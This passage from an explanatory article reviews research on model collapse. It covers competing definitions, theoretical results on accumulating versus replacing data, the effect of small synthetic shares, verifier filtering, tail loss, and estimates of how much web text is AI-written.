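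*Position*, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and two colleagues wrote in 2025, turns this into conditions that realistic research should meet. Computing power and datasets should grow, as they did for Meta's Llama models, whose training sets went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Data quality should improve, because companies get better at filtering and newer models write better text. Synthetic data should be added to the real data, and the real share should fall. The paper weighs earlier studies by how well they meet these conditions and calls model collapse "a mischaracterized and overstated threat".

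*Position* also argues that complete collapse would take unrealistically long, even under replace. In the finite-vocabulary example from the *Nature* paper, the number of generations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points, and the web holds roughly a quadrillion tokens of text. This is a fair answer to the most alarming headlines, but it offers little reassurance about rare values, many of which can disappear in the first generation. *Position* itself predicts that some of the real tails will be lost and says that nobody knows how much or how fast.

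*Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, a 2024 article from the AI news outlet Transformer, also called the fears overstated, but added "at least for now". It reported that companies check synthetic data with automatic tests or human reviewers and use it to fill gaps in human data. The researcher Pablo Villalobos expected that the filters that already remove spam from web data would also remove poor AI text. Yunzhen Feng, who studies model collapse, thought synthetic data would still improve models, but perhaps less than human data would. Nobody had tried it at the largest scale.

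The shrinking share of real data is a harder problem for the accumulation argument than its proponents sometimes suggest. In the regression example, the error stays bounded even though the share falls to 1/n. Even if each new batch of synthetic data doubled the pool, the same calculation would give a limit of 1.5V, because larger batches contain less noise. But this result covers only noise, which averages out, unlike a systematic error such as the blur of a KDE or a habit of avoiding rare words. If the pool doubled every time, Borji's KDE would still add h²/2 to the pool's variance in each round, half as much as under replace. *Position* does acknowledge that some of the guarantees require synthetic data to grow no faster than linearly.

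The experiments with neural networks don't settle the question, because they stop before the share of real data becomes very small. Real data still made up 25% of the training data for the fourth TinyStories model, about an eighth for the last molecule model, and 10% for the tenth Gemma model. Only the toy settings ran for 100 generations, by which point the share had fallen to 1%.

That last Gemma figure is the same share that Shumailov and colleagues kept in their milder experiment, where perplexity rose only slightly. The two groups' results are much closer than their papers' titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues ended their paper by asking people to preserve access to the original data and keep new data from humans available. Yarin Gal, one of the paper's senior authors, argued in the computing magazine CACM (2025) that model collapse is an important consideration but not the imminent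 disaster that some news coverage described.

The remaining disagreement is largely about who has the old data. *Position* says the leading AI companies need do nothing more because they already collected text when people wrote most of the web. Shumailov and colleagues worry about developers who come later, and write of a "first mover advantage" for those who gathered their data before AI text became common. An old archive also contains nothing about later events, so to cover them every developer needs text that people are still writing and a way to tell it apart from AI text.

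## How much synthetic data is harmful, and how much real data is enough

Some of the disagreement is about words. For *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it:

- the test loss rises catastrophically
- the test loss rises at all
- the test loss grows without bound over the generations
- the variance shrinks towards zero
- distinct groups in the data vanish or blend together
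- the tails disappear
- the model produces things that the real distribution doesn't contain
- extra training data helps less than it would if all the data were real

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on photographs of faces together with a growing pile of generated faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, which they defined as error that grows forever. Nobody disputed the result, and the doubled error means the generator got worse under either definition.

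*Position* finds the same ambiguity in the OPT-125m experiment. The rise in perplexity levelled off, so the models did not collapse if collapse means unbounded error. But they wrote text that the original model would never have produced, which meets another definition on the list.

### Whether a tiny share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) make the most alarming claim about small amounts of synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they report that as little as one synthetic example per thousand can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model.

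Their setting is regression with a single round of training. Some of the training labels come from a flawed model, and the flaw stays the same however much data one collects. In a simplified version, the true weights are w, and a fraction p of the labels come from a model with weights w + δ. With unlimited data, least squares averages the two sources and returns w + pδ. The remaining squared error is p² times the flawed model's own squared error, and adding more data in the same proportions does not remove it.

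The table shows how large this floor is. The last column gives the approximate number of data points per weight at which ordinary sampling error falls to this floor, assuming that the flawed model's squared error equals the variance of the label noise.

| Synthetic share | Floor, as a fraction of the flawed model's squared error | Data points per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
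| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 11 |

One synthetic example in a thousand eventually stops the error from falling, but in this simple case the remaining error is so small that few people would notice it. At 30% synthetic data, the remaining error is large enough to be a practical problem.

These results are consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof that error stays bounded when data accumulates, because an error that levels off at a floor is still bounded. Their proof also covers only random noise, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues assume a systematic error, which a bigger dataset does not fix.

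### How much real data a loop needs

Under accumulate, the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. Dey and Donoho's π²/6 bound doesn't quite cover this, because it holds for a fixed number of generations as the datasets become infinitely large. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, cover this case for maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. They start with n real points and add n synthetic ones per round. With high probability, the latest model's error is of order 1/√n, the same as the first model's, regardless of the number of rounds. For this to hold, n needs to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

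The proof assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model family, that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the probabilities, and that the data is informative about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir also show that one can't simply drop these conditions. They construct a family of models in which the first fit is excellent and the second can be terrible, even with all the real data still in the pool.

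In that example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model assigns a probability of around 1/(4n) to values between 2 and 3, so when it generates n points, at least one lands there about one time in five. The model family also contains extremely narrow spikes, and the likelihood is highest when the next model puts a large spike on the stray point, so one such point is enough to ruin that model. Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial and doubt that collapse could happen this fast in a smooth family. They think neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. That seems optimistic for the condition about informative data, since many different settings of a large network's weights produce the same model.

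When nobody keeps the old data, the loop needs a continuing supply of outside data. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; a version appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) studies this for exponential families, which are models fully described by the averages of a few chosen quantities. Maximum likelihood sets the model's averages equal to the sample's. The next sample has the same averages in expectation, but random error shifts them slightly each time. If the quantities are bounded, the shifts can stop only when every data point gives the same values, so a loop that trains only on its own output always collapses. The finite-vocabulary argument in the *Nature* paper is one case of this.

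Adding outside data changes the outcome. Marsili told Giulia Foffano, for an article also called *Lost in Retraining*, that "a single new data point is enough to prevent model collapse". This means one point in every round. One point can matter even among a million synthetic ones because a larger synthetic sample dilutes the outside point but also reduces the random error it has to counteract, and the two effects cancel.

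A training loop can avoid collapse and still produce poor estimates, though. For a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, m real points per round and a very large synthetic sample, their formula gives the fitted mean a long-run expected squared error of σ²/(2m), the same as a model fitted once to 2m real points. With one real point per round, the loop never collapses, but its estimate of the mean is only about as accurate as one made from two real points.

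Borji asks whether collapse has a remedy, and Jangjoo and colleagues also consider one that needs no outside data. A prior or a regularisation penalty, which pulls the parameters towards values chosen in advance, can also prevent collapse. This worked in their model of interacting magnets but failed in a model of random counts, where every count still went to zero. Where it works, the model ends up reflecting the prior instead of the original data. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics behind their derivation allows.

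The newest result deals with the mixture one gets from scraping the web, where new human text arrives along with AI text and nobody has labelled which is which. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, repeatedly fit a Gaussian to all the data so far. In round t, a fraction r_t of the new batch is real and the rest comes from the current model. The fitted distribution converges to the truth exactly when this sum is infinite:

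Σ r_t × (size of batch t)/(size of the pool after adding it)

Each term is the share of the enlarged pool that consists of fresh real data. With equal batches, the second factor is roughly 1/t. The sum is infinite for any fixed real share, even 1%, and for a share that falls like 1/log t. A share that falls like 1/√t is too small to make the sum infinite, even though the total number of real points still grows without limit. Someone who could pick out those real points would eventually learn the true distribution from them, so learning fails in this case because the real points aren't labeled. The failure is mild, however, since the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice that of the first model.

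Convergence can also be extremely slow. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more and more slowly as the synthetic share rises above half. For equal batches, the recursion implies that the squared error falls like t^(−2r) when the real share r is below one half. With r = 10%, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when all the data is real.

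This is more hopeful than some work on image generators. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that training loops mixing real and synthetic data have a maximum safe share of synthetic data, which depends on the task. Turgeman and Tirer note that earlier studies with fresh real data either discarded the old data or assumed that one could tell real from synthetic data, so the results don't directly conflict.

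All three theories leave out important facts about language models. They assume that the model could match the true data distribution exactly with the right parameters, and that synthetic data are random samples from the model. But people prompt language models for particular kinds of text, often at settings that favour likely words, and publish only some of the output.

### Letting a verifier supply the information

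Filtering synthetic data can help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a regression model that is repeatedly retrained on synthetic data from its previous version, with a verifier (a person or a better model) accepting or rejecting each example. Without the verifier, each new model equals the last one plus random error, and adding the verifier also moves the model a fixed proportion of the way towards the verifier's own estimate in each round.

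If the verifier's estimate is right, the loop converges to the truth without any new real data. If it is slightly wrong, the model improves at first because the filtering reduces random error, then stalls or gets worse as it takes on the verifier's bias. If it is badly wrong, the filtering makes the model worse overall.

Yi and colleagues tested this with a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator's error on a standard measure of image quality had fallen to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without filtering, the generator degraded severely. The verifier's selections passed on some of what it had learned from the other 59,500 images. The verifier also rejected harder kinds of digit more often, so filtering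 can itself cause tail loss.

They also fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news. In each round they kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's score rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds. Without filtering, the score stayed near its starting value, so filtering improved the model, but the model did not collapse without it.

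### Tail loss comes long before total collapse

In the finite-vocabulary example, *Position* gives a time to total collapse that is proportional to the number of data points multiplied by the entropy, which measures how evenly the starting distribution is spread over its possible values. The formula is right for two values. If they are equally likely and each round has M data points, total collapse takes about 1.4 × M rounds.

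When there are many values, the formula overstates the time. After about 2M rounds on average, all the points descend from a single original point, just as the points in Borji's simulation descended from fewer and fewer ancestors. The average wait therefore can't be longer than that, however high the entropy, though 2M rounds is still extremely long for a dataset the size of the web.

Rare values run on a different clock. The chance that a value has vanished depends on how many times it appeared in the original data, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset:

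| Appearances in the real data | Lost after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

In this setting, a fact that appears ten times in a quadrillion words is as likely to be lost as one that appears ten times in a few thousand. These figures assume that each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data and that the model only copies what it was trained on. Keeping the old data prevents the permanent loss, and a real language model gives some probability to text it has never seen.

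### What happens in language-model pretraining

The largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), covers only one round. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text. One was web pages that a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote, either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers. The other was new "textbooks" that the same model wrote from outlines. They measured each model's loss on a varied collection of other texts.

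| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | no better |
| One third rewritten pages | same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | worse |
| One third textbooks | better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rewritten text in the training data was around 30%. For synthetic textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. Text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter model, and was sometimes worse.

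This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any synthetic data does harm. Kang and colleagues project that, with unlimited data and model size, nearly every mixture would reach a lower loss than web text alone. They note that *Strong Model Collapse*, by contrast, had reported harm from as little as 1% synthetic data in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. One explanation is that the regression theory treats real data as perfect, whereas the web text in Kang's study was unfiltered. Rewriting that text may have partly cleaned it, and a carefully filtered web dataset would have been a tougher comparison. The rewritten pages were also based on existing web pages, so their content did not come from the model alone. The textbooks, which were less closely tied to web pages, did more harm.

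Xuekai Zhu and colleagues go further in keeping the human text by replacing only some of its tokens with synthetic ones, and they prove that the error stays bounded. *Position* objects that the proof requires the number of edits to fall by a fixed proportion every generation, but in a test with GPT-2 it fell only slightly. If the number did fall that quickly, each model would be training mostly on real data anyway.

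Developers already use synthetic text deliberately. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from textbook-style text, and Meta gave Llama 4 a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns ordinary pretraining text into material for mathematical reasoning. In all these cases someone decides what to generate and how much to use, so these examples are poor evidence about AI text that enters a training set unnoticed.

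Judging the risk from web data requires an estimate of how much of it is synthetic. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web crawls. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Across the 2026 crawls, it was about 9% on .com sites, 5% on .org, and 1% on .edu and .gov.

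The 10% is fairly reliable as a trend, although the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The 35% is less reliable because, as Pew Research Center explains in its methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random selection. That leaves at most about 1,500 pages in the July sample. A separate study of newly published websites also found 35%, which is somewhat reassuring.

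If that figure is about right, humans still write most new web text, and the synthetic share is below the one half at which learning slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model. The comparison is loose because their synthetic data come from one model's own output, while the web contains text from many models that people have chosen, edited and posted. Developers also filter what they scrape, so the synthetic share of pages is not the synthetic share of training tokens. Nobody has published an experiment that trains large language models from scratch over several generations on that kind of mixed web text.
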